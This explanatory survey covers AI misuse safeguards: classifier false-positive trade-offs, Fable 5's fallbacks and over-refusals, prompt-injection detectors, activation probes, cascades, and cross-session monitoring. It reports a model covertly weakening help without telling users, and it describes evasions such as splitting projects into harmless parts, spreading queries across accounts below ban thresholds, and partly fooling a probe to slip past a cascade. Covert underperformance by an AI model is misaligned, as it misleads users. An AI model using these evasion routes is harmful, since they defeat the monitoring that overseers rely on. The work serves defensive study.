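McKenzie and colleagues also recommend keeping a product's filters separate from publicly available models. Even if every layer of the product gave identical refusals, an attacker could still practise on a filter that is available on its own.

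No published comparison among these tests isolates the effect of hiding which layer blocked a request. The test with the 33% result comes closest, because the attacker saw nothing from the target pipeline, but that also removed every other kind of feedback. Secrecy can't be the only protection, since an attack developed on one pipeline still worked on another in a third of cases. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers also suggests that hiding the layer may not be enough, because the attack needed to know only whether each attempt had been blocked.

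### Refusals that appear only in combination

Layers can also interfere with each other on harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their seven-layer system 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When they tested each layer separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one layer. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that every layer had allowed on its own.

Two of the layers change what the target model reads, which can make it refuse a request it would otherwise answer. Those changes also affect the activations that the probes read. An operator who tests each layer separately can therefore underestimate how many honest users the full system will turn away.

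## How many harmless requests do guards block?

Anthropic's production classifiers refused about one in 2,000 ordinary requests in late 2025, but an earlier version blocked about a quarter of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. The rate depends on the guard's threshold, what people ask about, and what the developer counts.

### Misses against false alarms

The table shows how raising the threshold makes a guard block fewer harmless messages but miss more harmful ones. An imaginary guard checks 10 million messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless messages and 4.74 for harmful ones.

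| Threshold | False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful messages caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 5,000 | 93 | 1.8% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 85 | 7.8% |

In the second row, the guard catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Because nearly 10 million messages are harmless, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and makes only 95 correct flags. Raising the threshold to halve the false alarms lets two more harmful messages through. A better guard that still caught 95% of harmful messages at a false-positive rate of 0.05% would raise about 5,000 false alarms, or 53 for each correct flag.

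If π is the share of messages that are harmful, r the share of those that the guard catches and f its false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is one in 100,000. For half of its flags to be correct, the guard could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless messages.

Each further harmful message also costs more to catch. Moving from the third row to the second adds 5,000 false alarms and catches two more. Moving from the second to the first adds 90,000 and catches four more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the damage each error does. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, an operator who wants to minimise the expected cost should block a message whenever its probability of being harmful exceeds

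F / (F + M)

If letting a harmful request through is a million times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. A company worried about biological weapons can therefore have a good reason to block requests it believes are harmless.

Developers often set a limit on false positives, then catch as many harmful requests as they can within it. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds for their chemical-weapons classifiers. They chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the false-positive rate by no more than half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For WildChat conversations with a single message, the limit was 5%.

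### Refusal rates on real traffic

The prototype in Anthropic's first bounty programme was too strict, refusing 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted topics, added training data and reset the thresholds. The improved version, which covered the same subjects, refused about 1.74% and stopped more of the recorded attacks. Their often-cited figure of 0.38% comes from another version, which covered only chemical weapons. That version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

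In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported the share of production queries that each of their four systems refused.

| System | Queries refused | Refusals per 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Production system, with an activation probe | 0.050% | 5,000 |

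These rates count all flagged queries, but harmful queries are presumably so rare that the false-positive rates are almost the same. The production figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without affecting users.

The paper describes 0.05% as substantially lower than the earlier 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, for a guard that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of individual queries refused by a guard that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The four rates in the table are easier to compare. They show that the production system refused about a third fewer queries than the separate filters, and slightly more than the two systems developed in between.

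### Messages, sessions and benchmark tasks

A guard's false alarm rate can be very different per message and per session. If false alarms were independent, a guard that wrongly flags 0.05% of messages would interrupt 0.5% of ten-message sessions and 4.9% of 100-message ones. Real false alarms aren't independent, because a user who asks one question about viruses will probably ask more. They cluster in fewer sessions than this calculation predicts, so converting one rate into the other requires detailed usage data.

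Benchmark rates also differ because test questions are much more technical than ordinary conversation. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on several kinds of harmless chemistry.

| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Users' chemistry questions from WildChat | 3.4% |
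| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

The first and third figures exclude refusals the target model made by itself. The researchers attribute the high GPQA figure to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, which supports this explanation.

Two guards with the same average refusal rate can also affect different people. Cunningham and colleagues set their activation probe and external classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, 0.1%, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

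### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of benchmark tasks.

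Anthropic expected many of these fallbacks to be unnecessary, because it had given the classifiers a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company argues that the larger margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets a request only slightly past the boundary reaches harmless material in the margin, and an attacker needs a stronger one to reach anything dangerous.

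The margin caught some trivial questions. The newsletter Understanding AI reports in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch. Fable 5 answered the question normally by the time the article appeared. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

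Goldman's article is mainly about a restriction in Fable 5, which deliberately gave weaker help with requests that appeared to involve building frontier AI models and didn't tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, a smaller share than the classifiers in the 2026 paper refused. But users can't report or work around a false positive they can't see. After researchers protested, Anthropic made these interventions visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

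Anthropic's three main announcements about Fable 5's false positives leave out much of what a reader would need to judge them.

| Date | What Anthropic reported | What the announcement omits |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | Rates per message and per subject, and the share of fallbacks that were mistakes |
| June 30 | A new cyber classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests | How many more |
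| August 7 | Retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests | The number of fallbacks before and after |

None of the three gives an overall miss rate. The closest figure is in the launch announcement, which reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests in an outside partner's test, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. The test was static, and the announcement doesn't give the number of requests.

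The lack of published miss rates matters most for the August update. If the retrained classifier correctly passes the requests it no longer flags, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful biology and on dual-use biology, which can serve good or harmful ends. Without miss rates from before and after the update, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

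The later Fable 5.1 again has a wide margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable in that field. Anthropic says the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

### Requests that the policy blocks on purpose

Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on something the classifier isn't intended to block. A professional whose work falls within the blocked category may be entirely honest, but the company wouldn't count that refusal as an error. Its published policy for Fable 5 sorts cyber requests into four groups:

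| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, or analysing logs after an attack | Allow, apart from errors in the margin |

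A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, can face constant refusals from a classifier that is working as intended. Anthropic says that context, including who is doing the work and with what authorisation, separates it from a crime. This information is usually missing from the text, or an attacker can invent it, so a better text classifier won't fully solve the problem.

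### Prompt-injection detectors and trigger words

A prompt-injection detector can mistake harmless instructions for attacks because both use words such as "ignore" and "cancel". Researchers call this tendency over-defence. In an example from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), a programmer asks whether it's safe to ignore a warning, and Protect AI's detector flags the question as an injection.

Li and Liu built a test of it called NotInject. They looked for words that were much more common in known injections than in ordinary prompts, then used a language model and three human reviewers to remove unsuitable ones. A language model then wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one to three of the remaining words. The table compares flag rates on these prompts with results on other harmless text and on real attacks.

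| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 73% | 97% |
| Protect AI detector | 43% | 14% | 49% |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, a general model | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| InjecGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% |

Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged 336 of the 339 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one harmless prompt, but it missed most of the attacks, which it isn't designed to detect.

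After first training InjecGuard, their own detector, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless prompts containing these tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. Its flag rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76% to 77%.

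The gain may be smaller on real text, because the same language model wrote both the extra training prompts and the test, using a similar method. *PIGuard* (Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the detector under that new name. In the study of twelve defences, this filter roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks an AI agent completed, despite its fairly good score on NotInject.

Newer guards for harmful content do well on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the harmless prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. But these guards mainly detect harmful subjects, so a harmless prompt containing the word "ignore" is an easier test for them than for a detector trained on injections. Li and colleagues (2026), a different team, found that inserting a single trigger word could increase false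 refusals by up to 50% in models trained to resist injections.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts about security, AI instructions and related subjects. They took 872 of these from public collections and wrote another 600 to resemble attacks. Their best detector had an F1 above 98 on text similar to its training data and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts there. But it flagged 31% of the 872 public prompts and 48% of the 600 written to resemble attacks.

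Shire and Kim trained each of their three detectors five times and tried thresholds across the full range, but no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public security prompts. In one training run, the detector gave about a third of all the harmless security prompts an attack score of 0.9 or higher, so a threshold high enough to pass them would also have passed many attacks.

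Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts written for the test, but many remained on the public prompts. This is the main reason to doubt that InjecGuard's gains carry over to ordinary use. Extra examples that matched the public prompts might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't test them.

Off-the-shelf detectors had the same trade-off. At its default threshold of 0.5, Protect AI's detector caught 86% of attacks and flagged 22% of the harmless security prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.002 raised these figures to 91% and 32%. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% of the harmless prompts, a much smaller share than its predecessor flagged on NotInject, but it caught only 37% of the attacks.

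Shire and Kim warn that these rates don't predict how often a detector would interrupt ordinary users, because they chose prompts meant to provoke mistakes. The rates are more relevant to a company whose users routinely discuss security or write instructions for AI models.

### Who bears the cost

A low overall fallback rate can hide a high rate for a small group of users. Suppose 2% of a model's sessions involve biology, and 90% of those trigger a fallback, compared with 1% of all other sessions. The overall rate is then about 2.8%, below the 5% that Anthropic reported, but biologists can hardly use the model for their work.

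Even after the August update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Researchers can lose a lot of speed as a result, since Anthropic says its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, the company called an access programme for scientists one of its highest priorities.

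Guards also block some harmless requests from security professionals, and the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon bypass did the same to programmers doing routine debugging. Developers using the API can be worse off than people using the chat product. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that flagged API requests were refused outright unless the developer had enabled the fallback.

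### Fallback models and vetted access

A fallback model makes each false alarm less harmful, though it helps a student much more than it helps a researcher who needs the stronger model's abilities. In the formula above, a smaller F lowers the probability at which blocking becomes worthwhile, so a company with a good fallback has reason to block more requests. The launch of Fable 5 fits this pattern, since Anthropic defended its broad classifiers partly by arguing that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal.

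Vetted access addresses the problem that a text classifier can't, because it provides evidence about the person asking. Suppose a vetting process admits 90% of honest applicants and 1% of malicious ones. The odds that an admitted user is malicious are then

odds before vetting × (0.01 / 0.90)

or 90 times lower than before. The developer can loosen the classifiers for this group and still face less risk from each request that gets through.

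By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic had two such schemes. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program and life scientists to the Life Sciences Verification Program. The second gives professionals access to several models with more permissive safeguards for biology. It came later than many scientists had hoped. Anthropic had said in June that some biomedical researchers could join an access programme within weeks, but in August it was still promising to close the gap.

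Vetting works best for people with an employer or institution that can vouch for them. Students, independent security researchers and small laboratories may find it harder to prove who they are, so they will still face some false alarms. Vetting may also work less well against the attackers Anthropic worries about most, because a well-funded group could set up a plausible company, recruit someone who already has access or steal an approved account. If the process admitted 30% of such applicants, it would lower their odds of getting access only about threefold, and each one admitted would face weaker safeguards than an ordinary user does.

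## What does screening cost in computing and delay?

Screening can add as little as 1% to the computation needed to run a model, and most guards add less than half a second of delay. Guards that write out their reasoning can add seconds. The operator pays for all the added computation, but the user notices only the calculations that delay the text.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard that scores a response after every token. On one H100 graphics processor, each scoring step takes 22.2 milliseconds (ms) for a single response and 23.7 ms for 64 responses at once. Sharing the processor among 64 responses reduces the processor time to 0.37 ms per token, which determines the operator's bill. Each response still waits 23.7 ms for its score, and that delay determines whether the guard can keep up with the target model.

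### Which checks hold up the reply

An input filter can delay the whole reply, because the system needs its verdict before showing any text. If the filter takes r seconds and the target model starts only afterwards, the user waits r seconds longer. The system can instead start both at once. If the target model needs f seconds to produce its first word, the added delay is then

max(0, r − f)

A filter that runs in parallel with the target model and takes 40 ms adds no delay if the model needs 300 ms to begin its answer. However, the model's computation is wasted on any prompt the filter blocks. Running the filter first avoids this waste. Wang and colleagues measured negative delays for some input filters on attack prompts, because blocking a prompt takes less time than answering it.

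An output check can score one token while the target model generates the next, so it adds delay only if it is slower than the model. Guards that read the target's activations are even easier to run this way. *PGuard* (2026) describes one that finishes checking the prompt before the reply begins, then scores each token of the reply using the same pass through the model that produces the next token.

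Other guards need at least a full sentence to judge. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use such a guard. The simulation used replies averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and a guard that takes 36 ms per check.

| Arrangement | Time added to the whole reply |
|---|---|
| One check after the reply is complete | 36 ms |
| Pause for a check after every chunk | 576 ms |
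| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 36 ms |

In the third arrangement, only the last check adds delay when the model writes 160 tokens per second, because each chunk takes 62.5 ms to write and the guard finishes its check sooner. At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes only 31 ms, so each check finishes about 5 ms late and the total delay rises to 102.5 ms.

These figures measure when the reply ends, but users probably care more about when it starts. At 20 tokens per second, the model takes eight seconds to write a 160-token reply. A system that checks only complete replies must either hide the text for those eight seconds or show it unchecked. The third arrangement holds back one chunk at a time, so the first words appear after about half a second.

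### How long different guards take

Wang and colleagues measured the delay that 13 guard set-ups added on harmless prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard, a small encoder, added a negligible delay, and most of the others added no more than half a second. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was among the slowest. Guards that could check either prompts or responses took longer on responses because they had to wait for the complete reply.

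A guard language model can also be fast if its verdict is a single token. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 ms per call for such a guard, depending on the load. One call in ten took longer than about 57 to 61 ms. These times exclude network delay. Most of each call is spent reading the prompt, which the system limits to 4,096 tokens.

In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) measured how much delay guards add to AI agents that handle private information. An unguarded run took 6.03 seconds on average. Llama Guard 4 added 0.38 seconds, or about 6%, while an activation probe added almost no time.

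| Guard | Added time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.055 ms per prompt | Das and Fioretto |
| Guard language model with a one-token verdict | 19 to 25 ms per call (median) | *Persona Guardrail* |
| SentGuard, 4 billion parameters | 36 ms per check | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 381 ms per prompt | Das and Fioretto |
| Firewall made of several language models | 2.82 seconds per turn | Das and Fioretto |

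The teams used different hardware, software and text lengths, so only the large differences are meaningful. Llama Guard 4 has three times as many parameters as SentGuard but took ten times as long, which suggests that both setup and model size affect the time taken.

Reasoning guards are slow because a language model writes one token at a time. A guard that writes c tokens of reasoning needs c + 1 sequential passes through the model, while a classifier needs one (*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 2026). In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) measured 9.8 ms per token for a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. At that speed, 200 tokens of reasoning take about two seconds. Repeating this after each of 16 chunks of a reply would take more than half a minute, so a reasoning guard is a poor choice for checking a reply as it appears. It is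 more practical as a second check on the few exchanges that a faster guard flags.

### What streaming loses

A system that shows text before the guard has judged it can stop the reply but can't take back what the user has read. If the guard needs r ms for a decision and the target model produces a token every g ms, Kavumba and colleagues estimate that the number of extra tokens shown before the block is

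r/g, rounded up, minus 1

Their own guards, with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per token. They kept up with both the model that took 9.8 ms per token and a 70-billion-parameter model that took 99.2 ms, so no extra tokens got out. A guard that took 23.7 ms alongside the faster model would let two extra tokens out, and it would fall further behind with every token unless it could read several at once.

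Two extra tokens rarely matter, but much more text can get out when a guard is slow to detect harm. On 813 harmful replies, the largest of Kavumba and colleagues' guards flagged the harm before the end of the sentence marked as harmful in 92.6% of cases, flagged it late in 2.5% and missed it in 4.9%. Even a flag that counts as on time may come after the user has read most of the sentence.

To get earlier alarms, the team trained the guard to predict harm before it appeared in a reply. For each partial reply to a harmful prompt, four language models wrote four continuations each, and another guard scored all 16 completed replies for harm. The average score was the training target. If 12 of the 16 continuations were clearly harmful and the rest harmless, the target would be 0.75, even if the partial reply contained nothing harmful. Anthropic's first output filter also learned to predict how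 a reply would end, but from one actual ending per example. With that method, a harmless opening looks dangerous whenever that particular reply turned harmful.

Checking a reply many times also gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. In Yu and colleagues' own test, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 92 on complete replies, but when it checked the same kind of reply sentence by sentence, it flagged 59% of the safe ones at some point. SentGuard, which was trained on partial replies, flagged 7.4% of safe replies on average over five tests. That rate is much lower, but still high for prompts that ordinary users might send.

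Stopping early saves some computing. On one test set, SentGuard classified harmful replies from only the first 4.7% of their text, which saved an average of 451 tokens per reply. Harmful replies are so rare in ordinary traffic that this hardly reduces total computing.

### The cost of a cascade

The largest savings come from using a cascade, which runs its expensive second stage on only a small share of traffic. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages per exchange and e is the share that the first stage escalates to the second, then

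average cost = c₁ + e · c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting the second stage's cost to 1 gives

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

so the cascade costs less than half as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Further savings therefore had to come mainly from a cheaper first stage.

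The production system replaced that stage with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing, and escalated about 5.5% of traffic:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about one-eighth of 0.43, which is again consistent with the reported saving. The table shows how much computing each of Anthropic's four systems uses, with the oldest set to 100.

| System | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 |
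| One exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 |
| Production system, with an activation probe | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier used more compute than the separate filters because it read the replies with a larger model. The drop from 150 to 27.8 is only partly due to the cascade. Anthropic had also moved to a newer model and made its software more efficient, and the new second-stage classifier would have cut compute by a factor of 3 by itself. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, compared with the 2.3 that the formula predicts. The published inputs are rounded, which may explain some of the difference.

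The table gives relative costs. Anthropic says its first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, and that the production system would add about 1% if it guarded Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with the table, which puts the production system at 3.5% of the first generation's cost, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The same guard would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

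A cascade's first stage can be crude because a false alarm there uses some extra computing but doesn't block the user. The production system escalated 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received.

The computing needed for screening varies between users. If a biology company's product triggered escalation in 60% of exchanges, screening it would take about eleven times the average amount of computing per exchange. Delay also varies. If a second stage held up the text for 400 ms, the average delay would be only 22 ms, but about one exchange in 18 would wait the full 400 ms.

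### How an activation probe works

A linear probe is little more than a weighted sum. As the target model processes token t, it produces thousands of activations in each of its layers. The probe puts them into one long list, h(t), multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results:

z(t) = w · h(t) + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The score z(t) can be any number, and 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t))) turns it into a probability of harm, so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

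Training a probe is harder than running it. The training labels mark only whether a whole exchange was harmful, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before the rest of the reply exists. Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training method in two ways to deal with this.

The first change is to average the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − 15)] / 16

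Without averaging, one odd token could flag a whole exchange. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2. The score of 8 alone implies a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average is −1.4, which implies about 20%. Harmful content usually spans many tokens, so it still raises the average.

The second change concerns which tokens the probe learns from. Imagine two replies that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful. The first reply's label is "harmful" and the second's is "harmless". Ordinary training would give every token equal weight and push the probe towards a 50% score throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the error at each token the weight

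e^(z̄(t)/τ) / (the sum of e^(z̄(s)/τ) over all tokens s)

This is a softmax, a formula that turns a set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the team set it to 1. If three positions have average scores of −3, −3 and 2, their weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the harmless opening as harmless, provided that it scores the later harmful text as harmful.

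The weighting also discourages false alarms, because a high probe score anywhere in a harmless exchange receives nearly all the weight. This suits a system in which one flag is enough to interrupt a reply.

Each change lowered the attack success rate on recorded jailbreaks, and using both lowered it most. The best probe, which read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It almost matched a separate guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and did better than a guard about a third the size. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it stores only one number between tokens.

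The probe is cheap because the target model has already computed the activations. For a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, Cunningham and colleagues estimate

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate guard with four billion parameters needs about 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. This comparison leaves out training. To train a probe, a developer has to run the target model on the training examples and collect its activations. Kavumba and colleagues note that the resulting probe is specific to that model, whereas a text guard can be reused with other target models.

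A probe also can't run until the target model has read the prompt. When Das and Fioretto used a target with 32 billion parameters, stopping an attack took 632 ms with their probe and 549 ms with Llama Guard 4. The probe was still far better for honest users because it added only 0.063 ms to their requests.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that these probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that a language model needs for the same job. The main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a short harmful request hardly changes an average over that much text.

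A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The probe that the team selected for further tests takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 9% of short attacks and 3% of long ones, although the team trained it only on short prompts. Training another design on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much computing.

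Using the highest score risks more false alarms on longer prompts, because they have more places where one can occur. One of the team's designs flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%.

In Google DeepMind's cascade, a probe scores each prompt. The system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues found that the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The probe's mistakes seem to be concentrated in the middle of its range, where checking with Flash is most useful.

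Those tests mostly used attacks that didn't adapt to the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its text, but researchers have shown that probes can also be attacked.

### What a cheap first stage lets through

The second stage of a cascade screens only what the first stage flags. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold in their first cascade low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from the company's internal red-teaming, but an adaptive attacker will look for attacks unlike those.

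Because the probe uses little compute, the operator has some room to lower the threshold and escalate more traffic. Escalating 11% of traffic instead of 5.5% would raise the compute used for screening from 0.055 to 0.11, about a quarter of the earlier cascade's 0.43. This would catch attacks that score just below the current threshold, but not those that the probe scores as plainly harmless.

In Anthropic's production system, fooling the probe also helps an attacker at the second stage. The final score for an escalated exchange is

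0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

For every point an attacker takes off the probe's score, the guard's score must be about 1.2 points higher to compensate. An attack that only partly fools the probe can therefore reach the second stage and pass, even if the guard alone would have blocked it. A high probe score can also block an exchange that the guard alone would have let through. Anthropic's red-team results do not show that the savings weakened the system, but they are too uncertain to rule it out.

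## Can monitoring across many messages catch what single-message filters miss?

In tests, monitors that combine evidence from many messages catch more attacks than filters that classify one exchange at a time, provided the monitors can identify which messages belong together. A single-exchange filter treats an attacker's thousandth blocked attempt the same as the first. It also can't detect a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a harmful project into questions that are each harmless.

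Splitting a harmful project into parts takes little skill. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a general language model divided 253 harmful tasks into an average of six subtasks each. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects. The attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs with all the parts in one prompt, 26% with the parts sent one after another in one conversation, and 37.4% with each part in its own session.

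Guards have trouble detecting harmful requests that are split into parts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* using the AUC, the chance that a guard scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split-up requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

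### From a flag to a ban

UK AISI recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for patterns across traffic. The AI company first logs each flag with the account, the time and the text. It then links accounts that seem to belong to the same person, for example because they share a payment card or a device. Linking is harder when people use the model through another business's product. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends that developers send a "safety identifier" with each request, which lets OpenAI trace activity to one end user.

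Next, a program scores each account or group of accounts over days or weeks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for near-duplicates of requests the system has already refused, and for sudden shifts from harmless questions to sensitive ones. Staff can review the highest-scoring cases and decide whether to warn the user, limit the account or close it.

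### What a limit of 50 flags would catch

Suppose a company reviews any account with 50 flagged queries in a month. Anthropic's production classifiers refused about 0.05% of queries. At that rate, an average user would have to send 100,000 queries in a month to trigger a review. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. If the classifiers blocked half of them, an attacker using one account would trigger a review after about 100 queries.

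An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts and stop using each account after 49 flags. The number of accounts needed is then the number of blocked queries divided by 49.

| Share of the 660,000 queries blocked | Blocked queries | Accounts needed to finish within a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 330,000 | 6,735 |
| 10% | 66,000 | 1,347 |
| 1% | 6,600 | 135 |

If each account cost $5, the 6,735 accounts would cost about $34,000, roughly a hundred times what UK AISI paid for its queries. An attacker with 100 accounts could use up 4,900 flags a month, so the attack would take more than five years.

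The same rule would catch some honest users. A biologist whose questions trigger the classifier 20% of the time would reach 50 flags after 250 messages, so someone has to read the conversations before the company bans anyone. The rule would also miss a harmful project split into messages that never trigger a flag.

### Adding up one user's requests

To catch harmful projects split across several prompts, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues kept a buffer of up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts each user had ever sent. A language model reads the buffer whenever the user sends a new prompt and decides whether the user is harmful. On simulated users with 10 to 400 past prompts, the buffer raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised that of the specially trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79.

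The buffer was a response to an adaptive attack. An earlier version read only the user's latest prompts, so an attacker could push harmful prompts out of its input by asking many harmless questions. The buffer keeps the harmful prompts, but Brown and colleagues found that enough harmless questions still greatly increased false positives.

Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, records what a user has obtained, whatever reason the user gave for asking. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the target model's output and marks every component on the list as present (1) or absent (0). If v₁ to vₙ are the lists of marks from n sessions, the user's inventory is

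V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Once any session produces a component, it stays in the inventory. Suppose an attack needs four components and the alarm is set at three. A user who obtains one in session 3, another in session 40 and a third in session 90 triggers the alarm at session 90, even if all the sessions in between were harmless.

Isak and Dressman compared three monitors on 336 scenarios. The first judged each session separately and caught 44.6% of the attacks. The second read the 20 most suspicious messages across all of a user's sessions and caught 72.0%. The third, Magnet, caught 75.0%. All three had similar precision, and most of the gain came from looking across sessions. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only about five more than the second monitor.

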